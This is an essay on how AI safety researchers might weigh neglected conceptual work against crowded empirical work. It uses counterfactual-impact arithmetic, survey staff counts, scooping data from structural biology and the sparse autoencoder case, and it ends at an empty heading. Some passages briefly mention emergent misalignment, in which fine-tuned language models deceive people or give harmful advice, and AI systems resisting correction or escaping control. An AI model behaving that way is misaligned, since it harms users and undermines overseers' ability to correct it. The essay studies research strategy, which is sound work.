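# Choosing between idiosyncratic conceptual research and crowded empirical research in AI safety

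## The two kinds of research and what is being compared

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Researchers and funders often have to choose between two kinds of project. In empirical projects, researchers run experiments on existing AI systems, mostly language models (programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own), and several groups often run similar experiments at the same time. In conceptual projects, researchers try to work out definitions, arguments or theorems about AI systems, including ones nobody has built yet, and sometimes one person or a group of three does all the work.

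A researcher's effect on how advanced AI turns out depends on what would have happened without them. Even a good experiment adds little if another laboratory would have published the same one a month later. A theorem that nobody else would have proved avoids this problem, but it adds nothing if it is wrong or never used.

### Two offers

Suppose a mathematician has just finished her doctorate and has two offers. One is from a team that studies emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned (trained a little further) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour may then deceive people or give harmful advice in unrelated settings. She would design new versions of the team's fine-tuning experiments and could hope for a paper within the year.

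The other offer is to work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which is associated with the researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Its goal is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, both human and AI, that specifies what it means for two agents to be aligned (roughly, for one to want what the other wants). Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, estimates that three people work full-time on this agenda, compared with 10 to 50 on emergent misalignment.

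If she turns down the experimental team, it will probably hire the next candidate, and even if it hires nobody, another group may run much the same experiment. Her part of the theory may never get done unless she does it, which is the theory's main attraction. The main worry is that she could spend five years on it with no good way to find out whether it was a mistake.

A researcher's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she does a piece of work and what would have happened without it. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site about doing as much good as possible, gives an example from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had not taken the job, another surgeon probably would have. If that surgeon would have saved 95 of the patients, the first surgeon's counterfactual impact is five lives.

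A researcher's replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have produced the same result if she had not. As Effective Altruism Concepts also notes, 80,000 Hours came to think that replaceability has only limited relevance to many career decisions, and economists treat it as a matter of degree. They measure it as an elasticity, which is how much the total amount of work increases when one more person offers to do it. Results can be replaceable as well as jobs. Our mathematician could be hard to replace on her team while the team's findings are easy to replace, because a rival group is about to publish the same ones.

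A further complication is that AI safety is a pre-paradigmatic field, meaning one whose members do not yet agree on its central questions, its methods or its standards of success. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, gives a feel for this in a passage that Arb Research reprint at the end of their survey. Over a decade he watched research partnerships begin with a sense of common purpose and then drift apart, because sooner or later two researchers would disagree deeply on a matter of taste. (He adds that in the spring of 2025 his own circle seemed to converge again.)

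The mathematician therefore can't infer much from the fact that only three people work on the theory. In a settled field, a small following for an old idea is some evidence that experts looked at it and found it weak. In AI safety, it could also mean that most researchers have different tastes and never looked. Arb Research found that technical critiques of research agendas are somewhat rare, but warns that its coverage of critiques is probably poor.

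### Two distinctions, four combinations

Whether research is theoretical or experimental is a separate question from how many people work on it. People often combine the two by talking as if few researchers do theory and many do experiments, which is a fair description of the two offers above.

A conceptual research agenda mainly produces definitions, arguments, theory or proofs, while an empirical one mainly produces experiments on existing AI systems or measurements of them. An agenda of either kind is idiosyncratic if it depends on assumptions or methods that few people outside one person or small group share, and crowded if several independent groups are working on it at the same time. All four combinations exist, and Arb Research lists examples of each.

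The learning-theoretic agenda and Steven Byrnes's programme on brain-like AI are both conceptual and idiosyncratic. Byrnes's programme tries to work out how circuits in the human brain produce social and moral instincts, in the hope of adapting some of them for machines. An estimated one to five people work on it.

Emergent misalignment is empirical and crowded. The survey describes it as a new agenda, yet already lists 17 outputs on it from Truthful AI, OpenAI and several other teams. Sparse coding, which tries to split a language model's internal activity into separate features that a person can interpret, is even more crowded, with 50 to 100 people and 44 outputs in one year.

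The "neglected approaches" programme at the company AE Studio is an example of empirical research in an uncrowded area. Its staff look for alignment ideas that others have passed over, then build and test them. One is self-other overlap, in which they train a model so that its internal representations of itself and of others become more alike, with the aim of making it less deceptive. The survey lists about 15 people, three outputs, and AE Studio itself as the funder. This is ordinary experimental work, so the mathematician would find out fairly soon whether her idea had worked, and she would have few rivals.

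Several groups work on corrigibility, which is a conceptual topic. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, and the theoretical question is how to design an agent with no incentive to resist. In the survey year, Elliott Thornley, Max Harms, John Wentworth with David Lorell, and a team led by Andrew Garber all published on this or closely related questions. Guaranteed-safe AI has more people working on it, between 10 and 100. They want to build AI systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification. Part of what these researchers produce is software and benchmarks, so the field is a less pure example of conceptual research.

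Corrigibility also shows that the answer depends on how narrowly one defines the work. The topic is crowded, but approaches to it differ. Thornley's proposal depends on the agent's preferences over possible futures, while Garber's team analyse a game in which the human and the AI each have information the other lacks. If Thornley had stopped working, research on the topic would have continued, but his particular theorems quite possibly would not have appeared.

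### How many people work on each side

The survey covers the year to 30 November 2025. The table gives a selection of its entries.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Listed outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Theory** | | |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |
| Natural abstractions (how minds form concepts, and whether different minds form the same ones) | 1–10 | 10 |
| Heuristic explanations (formal explanations of what a neural network does) | 1–10 | 5 |
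| Behaviour alignment theory (much of the corrigibility work) | 1–10 | 10 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of agency and decisions) | no estimate | 10 |
| **Interpretability** | | |
| Reverse engineering (finding the algorithms inside a model) | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Pragmatic interpretability (light tools for specific safety problems) | 30–60 | 3 |
| **Evaluations** | | |
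| Capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) | 100+ | 34 |
| Red-teaming (attacks on a model to expose its weaknesses) | 100+ | 57 |
| Scheming evaluations (tests for hidden pursuit of the wrong goals) | 30–60 | 7 |

The eight theory entries that have a staff estimate add up to between 14 and 73 people. The 14 interpretability entries add up to between 384 and 934, and the 12 evaluation entries to at least 361. These totals are based on rough guesses and count some people more than once, since Arb Research let the same person or paper appear under several agendas. The true totals are probably lower for all three groups, but the gap between interpretability and theory is more than ten to one, large enough to remain even if the guesses are well off. None of the three groups includes the teams at AI companies that adjust the training of current models to make them behave well. Those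 teams have over 500 people "in some sense", according to the survey.

The gap in outputs is much smaller, with 65 for theory, 202 for interpretability and 183 for evaluations. But output counts are a bad guide to how crowded an agenda is, and I would not conclude from them that theorists are several times as productive. The theory lists contain many forum posts, and an experimental paper can take a large team. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) page lists only three outputs for 30 to 60 people, and one of them has 35 authors.

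The staff numbers also have problems. Arb Research calls the survey shallow because its compilers are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry. The compilers collected more than 3,000 links from paper archives, forums and newsletters, used a language model to sort them initially, went through the results by hand, and then asked 50 safety researchers for a quick review. They describe this process in some detail but do not explain how they estimated staff numbers.

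Two corrections from readers illustrate the error. In a comment on the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the researcher behind one theory entry corrected the estimate of 1 to 10 people to "2". In the 2025 edition, a commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the titles listed for the three papers under its entry did not exist, although the links led to real work. The entry now has the correct titles.

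The survey also probably misses more people doing conceptual research than empirical research, which matters for the mathematician's choice. Its compilers used only public information, and they admit that they mostly fail to capture work that is at an early stage or hard to explain to outsiders. An idiosyncratic theory is likely to be both. Some agendas that look empty may therefore have one or two people working on them who have not published.

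### The dispute over who works on alignment

In June 2026 an argument broke out on the forum LessWrong over a much simpler count, the number of people working on alignment. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, claimed that almost nobody was, by which they meant aligning superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than any human. They wrote the post after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community worked on this directly.

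Their short list consisted of the Alignment Research Center, a theory group pursuing a research bet by Paul Christiano; probably Sequent, an organisation that had become public the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and scattered people at universities or working alone. In their view, most other safety researchers do indirect work such as evaluations, risk assessment and policy. They did not call this a mistake, and mentioned that neither of them worked on alignment either.

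One commenter, who considers the Alignment Research Center's work among the most promising on the hard conceptual problems, gave a very different count of "probably a few hundred people". The count includes research on supervising AI systems on tasks that humans struggle to check, how training generalises, interpretability and red-teaming, because the commenter expects many of the lessons to carry over to more powerful systems.

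The two sides disagree about which research counts, but hardly at all about who is doing what. In another reply, someone tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the short list, suggesting that we may learn little about superintelligence from what works on current models, and that people whose goal is to fix current models will drift towards methods that work only because those models are weak. Someone else asked why the list included Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge the answer, when that method would not scale indefinitely either. Nguyen and peterbarnett later added a note to *PSA* calling their original title unnecessarily provocative and saying they had no strong view on where to draw the line.

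Where the line is drawn, though, makes a large difference to how neglected an agenda looks. One more researcher adds 2% to a group of 50 and about a third of a percent to a group of 300. Sorting the same work differently can also change how neglected a problem looks. The survey puts two agendas under the heading of corrigibility, but Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) page lists six that might help with it, and 24 that might help with specifying human values.

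The right count depends on the mathematician's question. If she wants to know whether someone else would prove her theorems, she should count the people who might plausibly prove them, which is about three however alignment is defined. If she wants to know how neglected the underlying problem is, she has to include everyone who might solve it by another route or make her theorems unnecessary. Whether a few hundred experimental researchers belong in that second count depends on whether their methods will still work on much more capable systems, which she can't learn by counting people.

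## How to calculate what a research result changes

The mathematician can turn her question into rough arithmetic by multiplying four quantities:

> value of a result = (chance it is right) × (chance of uptake) × (value per year of having it) × (expected years gained)

Uptake means that later researchers, or people who build, test or govern AI systems, use the result. The expected years gained are the years during which the result exists only because she produced it. If another group would have published the same theorem 18 months later, then even if the theorem becomes famous, she has gained 18 months.

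A post on the Progress Forum, *distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, similarly separates how much an idea changes things from how much we gain by having it early. Its main example of a large gain is the work of Richard Montague, who brought tools from logic into the study of meaning in language. Without him, linguists probably wouldn't have applied those tools for a long time.

The formula is illustrative, and the numbers in the examples below are made up. It assigns zero to a wrong result, although a false theorem could do harm if a company relied on it. It also assigns zero to a failed experiment, although one can save other people from trying the same thing.

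### How many years a result gains

If other researchers would produce the same result at a constant rate of λ per year, they would take six months on average when λ is 2 and ten years when λ is 0.1. The chance that none of them has produced it after t years is e^(−λt). When λ is 2, this chance is 14% after one year and 2% after two. When λ is 0.1, it is still 61% after five years.

A result can also come too late to affect how advanced AI turns out. H is the number of years until that deadline. A researcher therefore gains the time until a rival reaches the same result or the deadline passes, whichever happens first.

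Medical statisticians use the same quantity to work out how long patients live, on average, within a fixed period. *Restricted mean survival time*, a methods paper on clinical trials, defines it as the average of min(T, t*), where T is the time to death and t* is the end of the period. This equals the area under the survival curve, which plots the chance of still being alive at each moment. For research, put the arrival of a rival in place of death. The area under e^(−λt) between now and the deadline is then

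> expected years gained = (1 − e^(−λH)) / λ

Assuming a constant rate λ simplifies the calculation, but λ might change over time if AI research agents make rivals faster. *Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values* gives the general version, which allows for this change.

With a deadline five years away, a researcher gains 0.5 years on a crowded project with λ = 2 and 3.9 years on an uncrowded one with λ = 0.1. A project succeeds if its result is right and people use it. If the crowded project has a 60% chance of success, its expected gain is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 years. If a year of having either result is worth the same, the uncrowded project matches that with a success chance of 0.3 / 3.9, or about 8%. On these numbers, the mathematician's theory is as good a bet as the experiment even though it would probably fail.

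Her answer changes a lot with the deadline:

| Deadline (H) | Years gained, crowded (λ = 2) | Years gained, uncrowded (λ = 0.1) | Success chance at which the uncrowded project breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.43 | 0.95 | 27% |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 1.81 | 16% |
| 5 years | 0.50 | 3.93 | 8% |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 6.32 | 5% |

A shorter deadline weakens the case for work that nobody else is doing. It hardly changes the crowded column, because a rival usually gets the same result well before the deadline. On the uncrowded project, the gain usually lasts until the deadline, so a short deadline cuts it heavily. If the deadline were only days away, no rival would have time to get either result, and the theory would need nearly the same 60% chance of success as the experiment.

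The value per year matters just as much. If a successful theory would be worth ten times as much per year as a successful experiment, every percentage in the last column falls to a tenth of its value. Defenders of a theory can easily believe in a ratio like this, and it's hard to check.

These figures also count time from the day she finishes and assume that no rival finishes before her. Suppose the deadline is five years from today, an experiment takes one year and the theory takes four. She has a 14% chance of finishing the experiment before anyone else, which reduces its expected gain to 0.07 years. The theory has a 67% chance of being first but leaves only one useful year, so its expected gain is 0.64 years. The break-even chance is about 6%, close to the earlier figure. But she could run four experiments in the time the theory takes. If each one starts a new race, together they gain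 about 0.26 years, and the theory needs a 24% chance of success to break even.

### When a result matters only at the deadline

The calculation so far assumes that a result does some good in every year that people have it. This is reasonable for a test of dangerous capabilities that companies run on each new model, since having the test six months earlier means six more months of better-tested models. It is also reasonable for a finding that other researchers can use immediately.

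Some results may matter at only one moment. Suppose developers need a certain theorem when they design the first AI system that could escape human control. If the theorem exists by then, it makes no difference who proved it or how long ago. The mathematician changes the outcome only if no rival would have proved it in time. The probability of this, e^(−λH), replaces the expected years gained in the calculation.

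With a five-year deadline, that probability is 61% for the uncrowded project and about 1 in 22,000 for the crowded one, so the crowded project is worth almost nothing. With a one-year deadline, the probabilities are 90% and 14%, and the uncrowded project breaks even with the crowded one at a 9% chance of success.

The figure of 1 in 22,000 assumes a known deadline, but nobody knows the deadline. If the critical moment is equally likely to fall at any time in the next five years, she has to average e^(−λt) over that period. The crowded project has a 10% chance of making the difference and the uncrowded one a 79% chance. The break-even chance returns to about 8%, because averaging over possible deadlines is the same calculation as adding up the years gained. The fixed-deadline calculation is apt only when the deadline is sharp and fairly predictable, such as a fixed date by which a government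 will adopt a standard.

### When results come in sequence

A small head start can be worth more when later results depend on earlier ones. In a chain of five experiments, where each takes a year and needs the one before, a researcher who completes the first one six months before her rivals also moves the other four forward by six months.

With λ = 2 and a five-year deadline, the whole chain of experiments adds about 2.4 years of having results, compared with 0.5 for the first experiment alone. If each experiment is worth the same per year and has the same 60% chance of success, an uncrowded theory that leads to no such chain now needs about a 37% chance of success to match the chain's value.

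Crowded work also keeps some value when only the deadline counts, because each result lets the next experiment begin. Other researchers would certainly have done the first experiment by then, but doing it sooner may put the field one step further along. If each step takes a year and the lead is six months, one more result has an even chance of arriving in time.

Finishing one experiment early lets the next one start early only if nothing else delays it. If the second experiment needs a model that a company will release next spring, finishing the first one early just means a longer wait. A theorem can also lead to a series of follow-up work, which possibly no one else is about to start.

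### What the rivals do instead

The formula assumes that a rival who loses the race produces nothing else, when in fact she can move to another project. Suppose the best project in a crowded area is worth 10 units and the next best 8. Without the mathematician, a rival does the best project and nobody does the other, so the area produces 10 units. If the mathematician takes the best project and the rival moves to the next, the area produces 18. The mathematician's counterfactual impact is then about 8 units, even though somebody else would have produced her actual result.

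This is probably the most serious objection to the simple calculation. It means that joining a crowded area is worth roughly as much as the best project the area would otherwise have left undone, which could be a lot if the area has more good ideas than people able to carry them out.

The same effect occurs in hiring. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a software developer who takes a job at a charity and is only slightly better than the next-best candidate. That candidate goes to a second charity and displaces a weaker developer, who goes to a third and replaces someone not fully qualified. Each step is a small improvement, so one extra good developer helps several organisations. If our mathematician turns down the experimental team, the chain runs in reverse, and part of the loss falls on whichever organisation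 ends up with the weakest hire.

Commenters under that post disagreed about employees who save other people's time. One argued that freeing colleagues for more important work can have a large counterfactual impact. Someone replied that this adds nothing if the next candidate would have freed them just as well. Both are right, and the same applies to research. If a rival's paper would have saved other groups the same time a month later, she can't count all the time that her paper saves them.

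Rivals also have to find out soon enough to change course. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, study firms that search by trial and error. Each firm benefits when its competitors work in the wrong direction, so it has a reason to hide its dead ends, and competitors waste money on projects that somebody already knows to be fruitless. Safety researchers have less reason to want each other to fail, but a group that learns of the mathematician's result when its own paper is nearly done saves almost no work. Any time saved may not go to something good either, since an engineer at an AI company who no longer needs to run a safety experiment might make the company's models more capable instead.

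### Sharing credit between several people

When people depend on one another's work, their counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the value of what they produce. Suppose a theorist and an experimenter together produce a result worth 10 units, and neither could have produced anything alone. Without either one, there would be no result, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10 units, for a total of 20.

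The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this double counting. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains it by imagining that the participants arrive in a random order, and credits each with the value their arrival adds. A participant's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. If the theorist arrives first she adds nothing, and if she arrives second she adds 10, so her average is 5. The experimenter's average is also 5, so the two shares add up to the total value of 10.

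Double counting can lead to bad choices. Suppose the theorist and the experimenter could each do a solo project worth 6 instead. While both stay, each has a counterfactual impact of 10 from staying and only 6 from leaving, so neither leaves, and the total is 10 when it could have been 12. If they used their Shapley values of 5 for staying, both would leave. But the total rises only if both leave, and it falls to 6 if the theorist leaves and the experimenter stays. Counterfactual impact gives the right answer for one person when everyone else's choice is fixed.

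The Shapley value does worse on the choice between crowded and uncrowded work. Suppose two researchers could each produce the same result, worth 10, without help. If either one left, the other would still produce it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of 5. If one of them instead did something worth 3 that nobody else would do, the total would rise from 10 to 13. A researcher who maximised her Shapley value would turn down the other work, because 5 is more than 3.

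Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove that this kind of failure is hard to avoid. They consider someone who can reach a result by several routes, with other people's work contributing to some of them. A credit rule might reasonably hand out exactly the value produced, give nothing to people who could not have contributed by any route, and give no extra credit when overlapping contributions are considered together. They show that under any rule that does all three, credit depends only on the route actually taken, and such rules can reward the worst choice.

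In the example, the creator can either do everything herself and produce something of tiny value, or use a route where a colleague's work supplies a value of 1 and she adds nothing. She earns the tiny value by the first route and zero by the second, so she picks the first, however small its value. The Shapley value has all three properties, so it has this problem.

Without the third property, a rule can reward the best choice. One such rule splits the credit equally among everyone who could have made a difference by any route, including people whose work the creator never used. The theorem is about how to produce a given result, so it doesn't settle which question a researcher should work on, but it shows that a fair way to divide credit can be a poor guide to action. The mathematician would do better to use counterfactual impact for her own decision and keep the Shapley value for dividing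 credit with collaborators, or for planning with people who will change their plans with hers.

### If everyone makes the same calculation

The rate at which other researchers would reach the same result depends on what they choose to work on. If they all read the same estimate of that rate and act on it, the estimate will no longer be accurate.

Suppose ten rival groups each contribute 0.2 to λ, for a total of 2, and every group could move to its own uncrowded project with λ = 0.1 and a 20% chance of success. With a five-year deadline, the uncrowded project scores 0.79 and the crowded one 0.3, so a group should leave. As groups leave, the crowded project's score rises. Leaving is still slightly better for a group with four rivals, but staying is better once only three remain.

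If they all leave at once instead, nobody produces the result they all thought was inevitable. The formerly crowded project would score 0.6 × 5 = 3 for anyone who stayed, nearly four times as much as the alternative. Groups can avoid this by moving one at a time and checking who is left, or by telling each other their plans.

### Richard Ngo's criticism

These calculations give people plenty of room to reach the answer they wanted. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, made that charge in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research at the leading AI companies. There are so many ways the future could go, or the past could have gone without a particular person, that someone with a motive can focus on the ones that suit them. Ngo mainly criticizes safety researchers inside the companies, who he thinks used such arguments to deceive themselves and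 others about why they were doing work that also made AI more capable.

ChatGPT is one of his examples. He doesn't remember well how its makers justified the launch in safety terms, but expects they reasoned that someone else would do it if they didn't. He says the people most likely to do it instead were also researchers with safety motives, who were reasoning the same way. If he is right, each group treated a high λ as a fact about the world when it was partly a result of the other groups using the same justification. This is the reverse of the mass desertion problem, since everybody stays in because they expect everybody else to.

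People can also wrongly apply the discount to only the benefits or only the harms of research. If a rival would soon have done the same work, both shrink. One commenter under Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count the good effects as counterfactual but not the bad ones. A forum post, *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, finds a similar inconsistency in how people compare research areas. Some argue that work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is less counterfactual than alignment research because aligned AI systems could do it later, but AI companies plan to hand much of alignment research to AI systems too, so the same discount should apply there.

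Ngo advises choosing as if on behalf of many people, since others may copy the choice or reason the same way. He expects this to favour research that rewards deep investigation over work that looks helpful only at the margin. He compares arguments for marginal work to those of an investor who admits the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts.

Sam, a commenter who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (research on supervising AI systems when humans struggle to check the systems' work), gave the most detailed reply. He said he would change course if work like his had made things worse overall, but that Ngo had assumed its benefits were close to zero without a careful analysis. Ngo answered that such an analysis would depend on counterfactuals that nobody can evaluate reliably.

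That answer goes too far for the mathematician, who has to choose between two offers. Unless she estimates what would happen without her, she can't tell a neglected theorem from one that three groups are about to prove. Ngo's own rule also requires judging which research rewards depth, and someone who already loves a theory will find depth in it. Still, his warning applies to her. She will be inclined to guess a low λ and a high chance of success if she wants to do theory, and the opposite if she wants the experimental team's salary and colleagues.

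Incentives push most people towards visible work. In another comment, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable. The group chose not to write these ideas up and continued its theoretical work on agents made of other agents. It got almost no credit for holding back, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

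Ngo also proposes that people publicly state the beliefs behind their decisions, and admit it when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Estimates of the rival arrival rate can be checked this way. An estimate of λ = 2 implies an 86% chance that somebody else produces the result within a year, and λ = 0.1 implies a 26% chance within three years. The mathematician could write down these probabilities for a dozen results she is considering, leave most of them alone, and count how many appear.

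## How soon others would do crowded empirical work

The economists Hill and Stein (2025) made a count of this kind for structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They wanted to estimate how much a team loses when it is scooped, meaning that a rival publishes the same discovery first, so they had to work out how often this happens. Their answer is probably the closest thing to a measured rival arrival rate in any science.

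### Races in structural biology

Hill and Stein chose the field for its records. Journals require scientists to upload a structure to the Protein Data Bank before publishing it. The data bank logs the date but hides the structure until publication, usually two to six months later. It also groups proteins by similarity. Hill and Stein could therefore look for pairs of teams that had each uploaded the same or a very similar protein before either could see the other's work. Since both teams had finished, the losing team would very likely have made the discovery public without the winner.

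In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, worked on the structure of the same enzyme. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine uploaded its structure a week before Leiden, in March 2013. Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August, so without the Irvine team, the structure would have come out two months later. *Science* published the Irvine paper, which received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a more specialised journal and received 39.

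Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving just under 5% of the 67,297 structures in their sample. A team's chance of getting scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it was about 3%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.09 per year if that wait lasts four months. The mathematician's uncrowded theory had a λ of 0.1 in the earlier examples, so the average project in a secretive and competitive experimental field was about as uncrowded as her theory.

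The 3% average probably understates the risk for a team solving a new structure. Structures in races collected 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest, so the projects most worth doing had the most rivals. Hill and Stein explain this in *Race to the Bottom* with a model in which promising projects attract more entrants, who then rush, at some cost to quality. The data bank also holds about six entries for each group of similar proteins, and many of these are follow-ups that nobody was racing to publish.

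The count also leaves out many teams that lost earlier. Where the records include the date of data collection, Hill and Stein found 1,778 teams that lost to rivals after collecting their data but before uploading a structure, compared with 979 that lost after uploading. The records don't include teams that gave up without uploading anything.

When teams raced, the winner gained little time. Among teams that had already uploaded, the loser's structure came out about 4.3 months after the winner's on average. For teams that lost before uploading, the gap was 2.1 years, but they chose to spend much of that time expanding their projects.

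Most projects thus have no close rival, while a few have one only months behind. A single λ for a whole field doesn't capture this difference, so the mathematician needs an estimate for each experiment. Suppose half the experiments open to her have λ = 4 and half have λ = 0.1. With a five-year deadline, doing one of the first kind gains 0.25 years and doing one of the second gains 3.9, for an average of 2.1. Using the average λ of 2.05 for all of them would give 0.5 years, about a quarter of the right answer.

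### What the losers did and what losing cost them

The value of joining a crowded area depends partly on what displaced rivals do next, and here there is some evidence. Teams that learned they had lost before uploading spent about 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams that lost later. They more often added further structures, and they wrote more about what the protein does. They also made more use of a technique that solves a new structure with the help of a similar known one, so the winner's work probably helped them. Their effort mostly went into extending the same discovery. (These are the teams that carried on, who were presumably the most determined.)

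Being scooped did less harm than scientists feared. Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the papers that beat them, or 44% of the pair's combined citations. The scooped scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and 34% fewer for those early in their careers.

A researcher who loses a race to publish can get far more credit than her counterfactual impact justifies. If her paper confirms a structure that a rival published four months earlier, she has added a useful check and perhaps little else, yet she gets nearly half the citations. Judging crowded work by its citations would therefore overrate it.

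Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance of getting scooped between submission and publication. Their average guess was 27%, about nine times the real figure. Over four months, this guess implies a λ of about 0.9. A scientist who believed it would expect their work to bring a result forward by about one year before a five-year deadline, while the measured rate implies about four years. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), his business school's magazine, that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply, but the gap is large. The mathematician shouldn't treat her fear of rivals as an estimate of λ.

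Surveys of whole careers can make rivalry look more common than this. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom reported in *Competition in Science* (1974) that more than 60% of American scientists had been anticipated at least once, meaning someone else had published their discovery first. About a third were concerned that this might happen to their current work. According to Hong and Walsh's *For Money or Glory?* (2008), his 1966 survey had 1,947 respondents and a response rate of 89%.

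The two findings are compatible. If a scientist publishes 50 papers and each has a 1.8% chance of being anticipated, the chance that it happens at least once is 60%. With 20 papers, a 4.5% chance per paper gives the same result. This calculation is rough, because Hagstrom found that scientists who published a lot and were often cited were more likely to be anticipated. A scientist who has been scooped once could still have had a low λ on most projects.

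Rivalry has probably grown since then, though not in every field. Hong and Walsh compared Hagstrom's survey with a smaller one from 1998. The share of experimental biologists at least slightly concerned about being scooped rose from 63% to 81%, while the share of physicists hardly changed.

### What carries over to machine learning

A protein has one correct structure, so two competent teams working on it will produce nearly the same result. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where several papers on the minimum wage can come out in quick succession without one making the others pointless, because they use different methods and settings.

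Safety experiments on language models are often closer to the economics case. Two teams studying emergent misalignment may train different models on different kinds of bad behaviour. Suppose a rival's paper would provide 70% of what people would learn from the mathematician's experiment, with λ = 2 for that part and λ = 0.1 for the rest. With a five-year deadline, her expected gain is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3.9, or about 1.5 years. That is three times what it would be if the rival's paper replaced all of hers.

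However, experiments can be much faster in AI safety than in structural biology. A protein structure typically takes one to two years from data collection to upload, and the X-ray measurements require a large specialised facility. A small fine-tuning experiment can take only weeks on rented computers. Many groups can start follow-ups almost as soon as a surprising result appears, so λ for the obvious next experiment is probably much higher than in structural biology.

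Machine learning researchers also usually post their papers online before peer review, whereas 80% of the structural biologists surveyed said they rarely or never did. Early posting reduces wasted work by letting a rival stop or change course sooner, but it also makes a good idea easy to copy. Machine learning has no equivalent of the data bank, so nobody knows how many teams drop a project after seeing someone else's paper.

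### Sparse autoencoders

One well-documented near-tie in AI safety concerns sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding research. The individual neurons of a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron activity. Each neuron then takes part in many features.

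A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. It takes the list of neuron activations at one point in the model, x, and turns it into a much longer list of features, f. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

> f = ReLU(Wx + b)
>
> x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W and D and the offsets b and c are what the network learns. In the standard version, researchers train it to make the following quantity small:

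> ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt activations match the real ones. The second keeps most features at zero, and α controls how strongly. A piece of text then activates only a few features, and researchers hope each one corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal language.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. The five authors' affiliations included EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. On 4 October, 24 authors at Anthropic released a paper on the same method, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They applied it to a one-layer transformer, a very small language model, and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according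 to Anthropic's announcement.

If the independent team had never started, Anthropic's paper would presumably still have made the method public, at most about a month later. Without Anthropic's team, the method would already have been public, but the field would have lost Anthropic's other contributions, including a catalogue of features that anyone could browse and the attention that a well-known company attracts. That attention may have mattered more than the date, but it's hard to measure. The independent paper also got some recognition, and the International Conference on Learning Representations published a version of it by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

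It is much harder to estimate how long a third team would have taken if neither of these two had existed. Treating the month between the two papers as a single draw from a constant arrival rate gives a best guess of λ = 12 per year. But one gap is very weak evidence, and the 95% range runs from about 0.3 to 44. With a five-year deadline, that means doing the work could bring a result forward by anything from eight days to 2.6 years. People also remember this case because the papers came out so close together, which biases the guess upwards. And both teams started from the superposition hypothesis, which Anthropic researchers had developed in public the year before, so the timing of the two papers wasn't independent.

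The topic then grew quickly, and by late 2025 it was one of the most crowded in the field. Both papers may have caused some of that growth, so it doesn't show that the method would have arrived just as soon without them.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave less priority to research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Arb Research lists the team's post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, among the company's outputs for that year. A downstream task is a practical use of a tool, as opposed to a test of the tool itself. The team's main downstream task was detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and classifiers built on SAE features did worse at it than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

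Several of the same researchers later wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which is part of the pragmatic interpretability agenda. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes this agenda as giving up the aim of completely reverse-engineering a model.

This makes the loss of either 2023 team seem less serious. Having the method a month sooner also meant finding out a month sooner where it fails, and an extra month with a tool of limited practical use isn't worth much. A fair guess is that losing either team would have delayed the field by between a few weeks and a few months. The upper end allows for the attention that Anthropic brought.

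DeepMind's negative result may have been harder to replace, because a team that has spent years on a method has little reason to publish evidence against it. If the post led ten researchers to move to better projects six months sooner, it redirected five researcher-years of work. Many people evidently kept working on the method, though, some with good reason, since a method that fails to detect harmful requests can still help scientists understand a model.

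### What companies have a reason to do

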